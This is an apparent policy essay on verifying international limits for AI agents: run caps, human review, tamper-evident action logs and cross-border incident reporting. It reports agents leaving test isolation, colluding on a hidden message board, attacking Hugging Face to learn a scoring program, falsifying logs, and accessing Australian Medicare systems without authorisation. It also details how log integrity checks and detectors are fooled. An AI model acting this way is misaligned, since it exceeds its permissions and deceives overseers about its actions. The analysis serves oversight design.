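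The caps would affect much more work inside AI companies. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. A limit of 10,000 per company would have stopped two-thirds of them. Another country would also have had difficulty checking whether the company was following the limit, because on the figures above, all 30,000 agents would fit on 3,000 chips.

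Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts each week after the actions have happened, but people look at only about 50 of the most serious.

Requiring a person to review the work after every 100 decisions would mean more than 320,000 reviews a day. At two minutes each, they would take over 1,300 people working eight hours a day, including weekends. The reviews would also slow safety research, which took about 12% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI-driven research in one week of July.

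A regulator could let an automated monitor count as a reviewer, but then a company could meet a human oversight rule without a person reviewing anything. Fewer but better reviews would be more useful, perhaps triggered by hard-to-reverse actions as well as by a set number of steps. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls on its public service appeared irreversible, although a Claude model made those judgements and couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones.

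The same research found that experienced users supervise agents differently from beginners. New users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, but after 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A rule that counted only scheduled approvals would ignore this kind of supervision. Counting it would also be hard, because a user who never interrupts may be watching closely or not at all.

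### The precedent of lorry drivers' hours

Governments already enforce limits on working time across borders for drivers on Europe's roads. The European Agreement concerning the Work of Crews of Vehicles Engaged in International Road Transport, known by its French initials AETR, dates from 1970, and its members include countries from Portugal to Kazakhstan. Drivers may normally drive for nine hours a day, or ten hours twice a week, up to 56 hours in a week and 90 in a fortnight. They must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving. The EU has very similar rules for journeys within its own territory.

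The agreement requires a tachograph, a device in the cab that records driving, other work and rest. Drivers using a digital tachograph insert a personal card that also stores their hours. They take the card from vehicle to vehicle, so switching lorries doesn't reset their nine-hour limit. A task identifier would likewise keep agents from resetting their run limit.

Police can stop a foreign lorry and read its records without asking its home government. Drivers must carry records for the current day and at least the previous 28, so police can check several weeks of records at one stop. Inspectors also visit haulage companies. EU law requires member states to check at least 3% of drivers' working days. If the checks were random, a driver who broke the rules on 50 days in a year would have about a 78% chance of having at least one of those days checked.

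Drivers and companies have often cheated. A magnet on the gearbox sensor can make the tachograph record rest while the lorry is moving, and some drivers use a colleague's card when their own hours run out. The EU responded with "smart" tachographs, which compare the sensor's readings with satellite positioning and let police read some data by radio from passing lorries to decide which to stop. This has made tampering harder but hasn't ended it. The system remains useful because companies that cheat regularly risk repeated checks, and because one driver's extra hour rarely causes a disaster, whereas a single agent run may do much more damage.

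The nine-hour limit is also based on human fatigue, which agents don't have. Rest makes people safer, but pausing an agent helps only if someone uses the pause to check its work. No research shows that agents become dangerous after a particular number of hours, so any figure in a treaty would be a compromise between the cost of reviews and the damage an agent might do between them.

The ease of copying agents is a bigger problem for the comparison with lorry drivers. A state issues each driver's card to one person, who can drive only one lorry at a time. A company can start another thousand agents in minutes, and no authority gives them identities. Police can also check a tachograph against physical evidence. If a lorry was in Lyon this morning and is in Warsaw tonight, someone has been driving it, whatever the tachograph shows. An agent's work uses electricity, but nobody can match a data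 centre's electricity bill to one agent's task.

The main obstacle to enforcing these limits across borders is that an agent can run in one country and act on a server in another without passing a place where police could stop it and read its records. Banks and other online services could create a kind of checkpoint by accepting agents only if they presented a signed record of their task, start time and last human review. This would give a foreign government some evidence about agents that identified themselves. But an agent breaking into a hospital's network would have no reason to present a record, and it could pretend to be a person.

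## Mandatory logs of agent actions

An action log is a time-stamped record of an agent's tool calls, their results and the permissions in force at the time. If a bank asked a visiting agent for a signed record of its task, that record would have to come from an action log. Companies already keep partial logs for their own use. A treaty would have to require fuller ones, and a foreign government would need some reason to trust them.

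### What an entry would hold

Take an agent that pays a company's suppliers. A useful log entry for one of its payments might look like this.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and task | Agent 4471, task 88, started by agent 4402 | Which run made the payment, and which agent started that run |
| Versions | Model release, agent software, approval rules | Whether the company had changed any part of the system |
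| Permissions | May pay listed suppliers up to £1,000 | Whether the agent stayed within its limits |
| Tool call | Pay £900 to supplier 216 | What the agent tried to do |
| Result | Bank accepted, reference 5530 | What happened |
| Approval | Manager approved £900 to supplier 216 at 10:02 | Who allowed it, and exactly what they allowed |
| Time | 6 March, 10:04:15 | The order of events |

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls the agent's number in the first row an agent identifier. The identifier can point to a particular agent or show only that some agent was involved. The paper suggests attaching an "agent card" that would list the agent's tools, its goals, the people responsible for it and any earlier incidents. The paper's proposed logs could also record how long an agent has been running and how much computing it has used, which a regulator would need to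 enforce a cap on run length.

Small omissions can make a log entry nearly useless. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that the seven compulsory log fields in a draft internet standard for identifying agents include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect. A company could comply by logging that an agent sent an email without logging who received it.

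A treaty should require the approval field in a log to come from a system that the agent doesn't control, and to name the exact action that the person approved. Zhao invented a teaching example in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the log records a click on a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the firm's authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions, has no record of a permission for that email. The confirmation shows only that the chat software registered a click under somebody's account.

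Storage wouldn't be a serious obstacle. If each log entry takes two kilobytes, a billion tool calls a day would fill two terabytes, and six months of logs would fill about 370 terabytes. The results of some calls, such as long web pages, would take much more space, so companies would probably want to keep only summaries of those.

### Who keeps the log, and for how long

Chan and colleagues propose that both sides of a tool call keep records. The company that runs the agent sees everything going into and out of the model. The service that the agent contacts sees only its own exchanges with the agent, but knows more about their effects.

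The countries these companies are in also matter for a treaty. Ansari points out that a request can come from one country and go to a provider based in a second, which runs it in a third on chips from a company in a fourth. The simplest rule seems to be to make the company that runs the agent responsible for the full log, but the government of that company's country may have no power over the data centre.

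Model providers currently keep records for weeks or months. According to company documents Ansari collected in May 2026, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers some customers the option of no retention. Google keeps similar logs for 90 days, or 60 days for certain advanced models. Ansari gives no period for Anthropic. These logs are meant to catch misuse of a model, and they don't cover what happens on a customer's own servers unless the customer's software sends it back to the model.

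European law will require longer retention for some systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires companies to build high-risk AI systems that can log events automatically. Under *Article 19*, providers of these systems must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, according to the online guide *record keeping*.

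None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. Whether the duties cover an agent depends on its use, so an ordinary coding agent may not be covered. Zhao adds that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute or who should write them.

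Six months may also be too short. An agent can plant a flaw in a program, and nobody may exploit it for a year. Another agent may also take over the first one's work. Chan and colleagues conclude that logs may have to last long after the agent is gone, and that investigators may have to combine logs from several agents. A treaty could start the six-month period when the whole task ends, instead of when the agent makes each entry.

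### How a hash chain exposes a changed entry

A company could edit its log to hide something before an inspector arrives. Hash functions make such edits detectable. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing the record almost always changes the fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint depends on both its entry and the previous fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling agents' permissions, builds its log this way with SHA-256, a standard hash function.

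A toy version, simple enough to work out by hand, multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the entry's number and the amount paid, and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses 0 as the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Tool call | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay £120 | 0 × 7 + 1 + 120 = 121 | 121 |
| 2 | Pay £900 | 121 × 7 + 2 + 900 = 1,749 | 749 |
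| 3 | Pay £45 | 749 × 7 + 3 + 45 = 5,291 | 291 |
| 4 | Pay £300 | 291 × 7 + 4 + 300 = 2,341 | 341 |

Suppose an employee later changes the second payment to £90. An inspector who repeats the calculation gets 939 for that entry, but finds 749 in the log. If the employee replaces 749 with 939, the third entry's fingerprint no longer matches, because it should now be 621. To hide the change, the employee has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the chain then ends in 651 instead of 341. Deleting an entry leaves a gap in the numbering, and renumbering the later entries changes their fingerprints.

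The toy function is easy to cheat. Changing £900 to £1,900 leaves the last three digits the same, so the inspector wouldn't notice. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second record with the same fingerprint.

An employee who alters a log and recalculates its whole chain of fingerprints will escape detection unless someone outside the company knows the original final fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log kept entirely within the operator's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the operator. Under a treaty, each company could send its latest fingerprint to the other governments every hour. A SHA-256 fingerprint takes up 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the entries, but it would allow those governments to detect changes to anything more than an hour old.

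A Merkle tree lets the company show that one entry belongs to the log without handing over the rest. For a log of four entries, the company first takes a fingerprint of each entry and calls the fingerprints A, B, C and D. It combines A and B into a new fingerprint, AB, and C and D into CD. It then combines AB and CD into a single fingerprint, the root, and sends that abroad.

If an inspector later asks about the third payment, the company hands over that entry with the fingerprints D and AB. The inspector calculates C from the entry, combines it with D to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the result with the root. The other three payments stay secret. For a log of a million entries, the inspector needs only about 20 fingerprints. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a chain, a tree and encrypted entries that the operator can disclose one at a time.

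### What a signature proves

Anyone can calculate a hash chain, so the chain doesn't show who wrote it. A digital signature does, provided that the signer's key is secure. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and other people use a matching public key to check it. A signed tool call would work like this:

1. The model writes a request to pay £900 to supplier 216.
2. The company that runs the model adds the model version and the time, and takes a fingerprint of the whole request.
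3. It signs the fingerprint with its private key.
4. An inspector takes a fingerprint of the request in the log and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

If a customer changes £900 to £90 in its own copy, the signature no longer matches, and the customer can't make a new one without the model company's key.

Simpler versions are already in use. Ansari reports that Anthropic signs its models' reasoning, while Google's signatures also cover tool calls. If a required signature is missing, Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects the next request. But each company checks its own signatures, and neither offers the full version, which an outsider could check.

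Ansari calls signed tool calls the "most structurally robust" of the twenty mechanisms in his study. He rated each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, from an amateur user to a state that runs the models itself. Signing was adequate against five and partly effective against four, and the other three didn't apply. He rated it partly effective against the state running its own models because the state would have to compromise the system that holds the signing keys.

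I think this rating is too generous for a treaty. A government suspected of cheating may already have the key, or may be able to order a company to use it. It can then sign a false entry with a valid signature. Signing is much stronger when the key is abroad, because a company that uses a model run by a foreign company can't forge the foreign company's signature. But that protection disappears when a state runs its own model or one it has downloaded.

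A suspect government's signature on a log still has some value, because the government can't easily change its story once it has handed the log over. If a foreign bank then produces a record of a payment that contradicts the log, other governments have evidence of a false declaration, though the accused government could claim that someone stole its signing key.

### An intact log can be incomplete

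A log has integrity if nobody has altered its entries, and it is complete if it records every action. Hash chains and signatures protect only integrity. *Agent Flight Recorder* excludes completeness from its goals because its software can protect only the events that reach it.

Zhao's invented firm has this problem. The agent's log passes every test of its hash chain and signatures, and it contains three external emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, a separate system that handles all outgoing email, recorded four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

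Zhao proves that better cryptography can't solve the problem of actions missing from a log. Suppose an agent sent three approved emails in a month, and compare that with a month in which it also sent an unapproved email that was never logged. The logs are identical, so an inspector who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. A verdict that every email had approval would be wrong in the second case. Proving a violation is easier, because a single email is enough if it isn't on an independent and complete list of approvals.

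In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on real software. An agent's harness is the program that carries out the model's tool calls, and it usually writes the log too. They added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness falsify its records as it wrote them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check as intact.

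Logs can also lose entries when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply without recording the reply or the rejection. For this and one other reason, replies were missing from the records of 19 of its 28 runs with one model. Reports in July 2026 also described agents falsifying logs. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

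Reading the logs more carefully doesn't help much in detecting alterations. The researchers made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked readers whether the records had been altered. One AI model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the genuine ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the genuine ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the genuine ones.

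### Random checks

An inspector with access to other evidence, such as bank statements, can check a random sample of entries. Suppose 0.1% of the entries in a log are false. The chance that 3,000 random checks include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.999^3,000 ≈ 95%

The size of the log barely affects how well sampling works, so 3,000 checks are about as effective for three million entries as for three billion. But as with re-running an agent's requests, sampling is much better at catching common violations than rare ones. If one entry in 100,000 is false, 3,000 checks have only a 3% chance of finding one.

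An inspector can't find missing entries by checking the ones in the log, however many they check. They have to start from other records and look for the matching entries in the log. If 0.1% of the payments in the bank's records are missing from the agent's log, checking 3,000 random bank payments against the log has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. Financial auditors already check in both directions, testing whether recorded transactions happened and, separately, whether all transactions appear in the books.

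### Records that the suspect doesn't write

The most useful outside records for a treaty are probably those kept by foreign services. If an agent in one country makes a payment through a bank in another, the bank has its own record, which the agent's government can't edit. An agent identifier in the payment request would help show which run was responsible. But this works only if the agent identifies itself and the service keeps good logs. If an agent acts only on servers in its own country, there may be no foreign record.

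A second log can also help check the one the harness keeps. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with every program the harness started and every file it changed. Their software then compared this record with the harness's log to find possible omissions, which appeared only in the record, and possible inventions, which appeared only in the log.

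The researchers fixed the rules before collecting any records, and in this test the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They then asked an AI model to invent entries that would get past the rules. Newly written text failed in all 65 attempts, but repeating a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the log worked all 35 times. After the researchers changed one line of the software, the model failed in another 50 attempts.

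They also tested a harness that changed failed software test results to passes before the results reached the model or the log. The record of messages to the model therefore contained the same false results as the log. But the ledger had also recorded the signal that the test program itself gave when it finished, which exposed all 11 false results.

These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the researchers assumed that whoever ran the computers was honest, but under a treaty that is the party under suspicion. The model provider's own records partly address this problem. The company had kept copies of all 708 requests in one set of runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. Such copies would be good evidence if the company were in another country, but a government that controlled both the company and the data centre could falsify both sets of records.

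A treaty ledger would therefore have to be kept on equipment that both governments had vetted, such as a network tap. Compute totals could reveal only very large omissions from it, because their margin of error is wide.

### Privacy and trade secrets

A complete log of an agent's work would be valuable to a spy. If an agent repairs a bank's software, the log lists the software's weaknesses, possibly before anyone has fixed them. Other logs would contain customers' names, medical details or a company's negotiating position. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's activities, information about agents becomes information about their users, and that governments could abuse it for surveillance. Ansari thinks that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to intercepting communications than to financial reporting.

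One reply is that each company could keep its log encrypted in its own country and send only the hourly fingerprints abroad. These would reveal nothing about the log's contents. If other governments later had reason to ask for the entries, they could use the fingerprints to check whether the company had changed them since, but not whether they were true when written.

A government could also claim that it had lost the log. In part of Zhao's example, a server's records disappear when the firm moves its storage, and the auditor can't tell whether an email was approved. Zhao treats this as a record-keeping failure, separate from whether the firm broke its email policy. A treaty should likewise treat failing to produce a log as a breach in itself. Otherwise, the worst offenders would get rid of their logs. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors of nuclear programmes can already treat a refusal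 to cooperate as a sign of a violation.

Privacy law may require a company to delete personal data from a log that the treaty requires it to keep intact. *aiAuthZ* does both by erasing the encrypted contents of old entries but keeping their fingerprints and the decisions they record, so an inspector can still check the chain. An investigator who arrives after the erasure can learn that the software allowed an action but can't recover the details.

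Governments could also allow access to the logs only after an incident. If an agent attacked a hospital on 6 March, investigators might receive only that week's entries about the hospital's servers, and the company would use a Merkle tree to show that these entries belong to the log. Chan and colleagues suggest that investigators who want to identify particular users should have to show a compelling need or get approval from an independent adjudicator. The weakness is that the company chooses which entries to hand over, and a Merkle tree doesn't show whether it has left out relevant ones.

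Searching the whole log inside a facility that both governments trust would avoid that problem. The inspector might ask whether any agent contacted any of 40 listed hospital servers without approval, and receive only "yes" or "no". Both governments would have to approve each question, because a rival could learn a lot from a long series of narrow ones. Even a truthful "no" would cover only the actions in the log.

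### Missile telemetry as a precedent

In the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange machine records at least as sensitive as agent logs. During a test flight, a ballistic missile radios measurements such as its acceleration back to the ground. Analysts can use this telemetry to estimate how much the missile can carry and how many warheads it can release. The treaty required both countries to broadcast the telemetry from nearly all test flights without encryption, and to hand over recordings afterwards with the information needed to interpret them.

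New START, which took effect in 2011, required much less. The United States and Russia exchanged recordings from equal numbers of missile launches, up to five a year, and each country chose which of its own launches to share. The treaty didn't limit how much a missile could carry, so the exchange served mainly to build confidence. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

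The exchange shows that rivals will share sensitive machine records when both benefit, and that they can quickly stop. But telemetry was easier to check than an agent's log would be, because a missile test gives off signals that another country can detect and an agent's run does not. Each country could pick up the other's broadcasts with its own ships, aircraft and ground stations, then compare them with the recordings. Satellites could detect the heat of a launch, so neither country could easily hide a test by leaving it out of the exchange.

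A treaty on agents could copy New START's small, equal quota. Each country could, for example, show the other the complete logs of five agent tasks a year. It would be better for the country receiving the logs to choose the tasks, from a list that the other had already fixed with cryptographic fingerprints. If the country sharing the logs chose, as under New START, it would presumably pick five tasks in which nothing had gone wrong.

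## Reporting AI incidents to other governments

Other governments would most want to see the logs of runs that went wrong, but they can't ask for those logs until they know an incident has happened. An incident-reporting rule would require the government of the country where the agent's operator is based to tell them about it.

Reporting an incident takes five steps. Someone notices what the agent did, and the company running the agent tells its own government. That government decides whether the incident is serious enough to pass on, then notifies the state whose systems the agent reached. Finally, the two governments exchange information until they know what went wrong. If an early step fails, the affected state has to discover the incident by itself.

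### Two incidents in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the model-hosting platform. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that the agents were probably its own.

The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR thinks they did so mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, which would have made the first step harder.

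The other incident involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), this happened during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. OpenAI learned of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

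OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to notice the Medicare access, depending on when in August it found out, and then between 10 and 40 days to tell Australia. A reporting deadline normally starts when the company becomes aware of an incident, so it would have applied only to the second delay. This gives a company with poor monitoring more time to report than one that watches its agents closely. A treaty could correct this by requiring companies to check each run's network records for unexpected connections within a fixed number of days.

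American companies have made a similar promise in a voluntary accord with the White House. They agreed to announce by 31 December 2026 how their internal controls would stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The other milestones CNA describes concern auditors, board committees, internal monitoring teams and minimum standards for internal controls. None of them requires companies to report incidents to the government.

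In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the affected government directly. This is faster than going through the US government, but it depends on the company being willing. A Chinese company might also need its government's permission before telling an American agency that one of its agents had broken into the agency's systems.

### What companies must already report

Several laws already cover the second step, the company's report to its own regulator.

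| Rule | In effect | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | In practice from 2 December 2027, when the first postponed high-risk rules apply | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
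| EU AI Act, Article 55 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025, voluntary | Signatories, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |
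| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to New York State | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures | 1 November 2025 | Network operators, to regulators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators |

The Code of Practice explains how companies can meet their duties under Article 55. Its deadlines start when a company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. If the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the company's first report was due by 25 July. In the Medicare case, a five-day limit would have expired by 5 September at the latest, but the Code requires companies to report to the AI Office, not to the Australian government.

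The Code also requires the company to update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and to send a final version within 60 days of resolving it.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" matters more than its deadline. The law lists four kinds. Two require a death or injury, one after a loss of control and the other after tampering with a model's weights. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No one has reported harm of this kind from either of the 2026 incidents.

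The fourth kind of incident, which needs no victim, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit that behaviour are excluded. OpenAI could argue that the falsified logs in the Hugging Face attack came from such a test. California could answer that the test was designed to elicit hacking, and that nobody had asked the agents to deceive OpenAI. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the exclusion applied, because the state can't dispute a report it hasn't received.

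China's measures set by far the shortest deadlines, but they cover cybersecurity incidents in general. They are written for the operator of the network that suffers the incident, so it is unclear whether a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had attacked a server abroad.

Reports under these laws would also be hard to compare, because each regulator asks different questions. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a voluntary common reporting framework. It has 29 criteria covering the incident, the harm and the AI system involved, and seven of them are mandatory for anyone who adopts it. Under the framework, each country decides who must report and when.

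None of these rules requires a government to warn another country. The EU is a partial exception, because national authorities there must immediately pass Article 73 reports to the European Commission. California and New York can't make treaties. Unless Congress creates a national reporting duty, the federal government depends on what companies volunteer and what the states forward.

### The channel between the United States and China

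The closest thing to a notification agreement for AI dates from September 2026, when Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. On 25 September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published nearly the same wording the next day, with "AI" in place of "SI". Both governments expected the dialogue's next exchange to take place in November.

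Neither government defined an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed notifications about AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). But the White House fact sheet doesn't explain what would count as an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). It is also unclear what kinds of notification each side would give (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

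Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Taken literally, Triolo's trigger would have required Washington to tell Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face, an American company, by another American company's agents, but Chan's probably wouldn't have. Neither trigger would have helped Australia, because it isn't part of the arrangement.

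Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without them, the officials responsible for sending a warning might learn about an incident from the news. He thought the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutes.

Political disagreement between the United States and China leaves little room to go further. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to open up American technology while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls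 US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, which also reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that future talks could cover responses to uncontrollable autonomous agents.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he said the countries were still setting up the direct channel. A week later, EconoTimes found that public statements still didn't identify who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what the recipient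 should do with one.

Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The article doesn't mention the incident channel. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". He didn't say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

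Bessent described a more specific result. He said neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But no written statement after the talks included the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

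The leaders talked about AI in November, but these accounts describe no separate session of the dialogue and no progress on the channel's rules. Beijing may prefer talk to commitments. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) quotes a Taiwanese academic who thinks China's aim was to keep "dragging things out". American officials had also opposed binding rules, so the lack of detail may have suited both sides.

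A channel also helps only if the other government is willing to answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China refused. A treaty could require a duty officer to acknowledge each AI alert within an hour. Regular test messages would help both governments check that the channel worked, but wouldn't show whether the other side would use it in a crisis.

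### Nuclear accidents

The Soviet Union didn't announce the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, and it took effect on 27 October 1986.

Under the convention, a state must notify potentially affected countries when an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for another country's safety. It must do so "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the accident's time, location and nature, then send updates. Each state must also name a contact point that is available around the clock. Reporting nuclear-weapon accidents is optional.

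Some apparent accidents have still gone unreported. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists led by Olivier Masson concluded in 2019 that it had most likely come from the Mayak reprocessing plant in Russia. Russia denied this, and no state has accepted responsibility. The levels over the rest of Europe were too low to harm people, so a state could have admitted the release and still argued that it was below the convention's threshold for reporting. A developer could similarly argue that an incident was too minor to report if an agent entered a government database but apparently took nothing.

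In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian missile test site, several Russian radiation monitoring stations stopped sending data to the international organisation that watches for nuclear tests. Other countries noticed the gap because the stations normally transmit all the time. AI companies don't send foreign governments continuous data like this, but the hourly log fingerprints described earlier would make a similar gap visible.

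### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which governments rewrote in 2005 and have amended since, offer a more useful model in some ways. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require notice. For others, officials ask four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
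- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a country must notify the WHO of a health event that meets at least two of four criteria. A similar test for agents could ask whether the agent entered a system without permission, whether it caused serious harm, whether its behaviour was unexpected, and whether the same model could do this elsewhere. The Medicare access would meet at least the conditions on permission and unexpected behaviour, although OpenAI found no sign of harm to patients. Attempts that safeguards stopped would need a separate rule, perhaps a monthly total, because there would be far too many to investigate individually.

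The WHO can also act on information from other sources, such as news reports, and ask the country concerned to verify it. The country must send a first reply within 24 hours. Governments gave the WHO this power after the SARS epidemic. The first known cases appeared in southern China in November 2002, but China didn't report the outbreak to the WHO until February 2003.

The regulations have had mixed results since then. On 31 December 2019, the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the website of the city's health commission. It asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, later than the regulations allow. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus more than a week before scientists published its genome on 11 January. The regulations got the WHO an answer within days, compared with months for SARS, but they couldn't make China share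 everything it knew.

A treaty on agents could copy the power to ask governments for information. When Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked, an international body could have sent the technical details to every member government and asked whether the agents belonged to a company in its country. With a 24-hour limit, the US government would have had to ask OpenAI by 17 July to search its records. OpenAI identified the agents itself three days later. It might not have found the answer within the limit, but it would have started its search with a description of the attack.

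### Checking a report and checking silence

When a government reports an incident, other governments can check much of what it reported. Investigators can compare the victim's records with the developer's logs, if the developer has preserved them. They can also give the same model a simulated version of the task to see whether it behaves the same way. If the government reported that an agent made 50 requests but the victim recorded 5,000, the government has to explain the difference.

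When a government reports nothing, other governments have far less to check. It may have had no incidents, failed to notice them or decided to hide them, and all three look the same from abroad until a victim or someone else sees the harm. Even then, the victim may not know who was responsible. For example, Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own agents. Whistleblowers could reveal some unreported incidents, but mostly those that enough people know about.

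Partners could get a rough measure of a country's honesty by comparing its reports with incidents that victims find independently. Suppose country A reports 10 incidents in a year in which its agents reached country B. Victims in country B separately find 20 and trace them to country A, and five incidents appear on both lists. Country A has then reported a quarter of the incidents that victims found. If that rate holds for the rest, the total is:

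10 × 20 ÷ 5 = 40 incidents

Wildlife biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It would detect careless reporting much better than deliberate concealment, because it assumes that an incident's appearance on one list doesn't affect its chance of appearing on the other. A government that wanted to hide incidents would break that assumption by reporting only those it expected victims to find. If country A reported 18 of the 20 and concealed everything else, it would appear to report 90% of its incidents.

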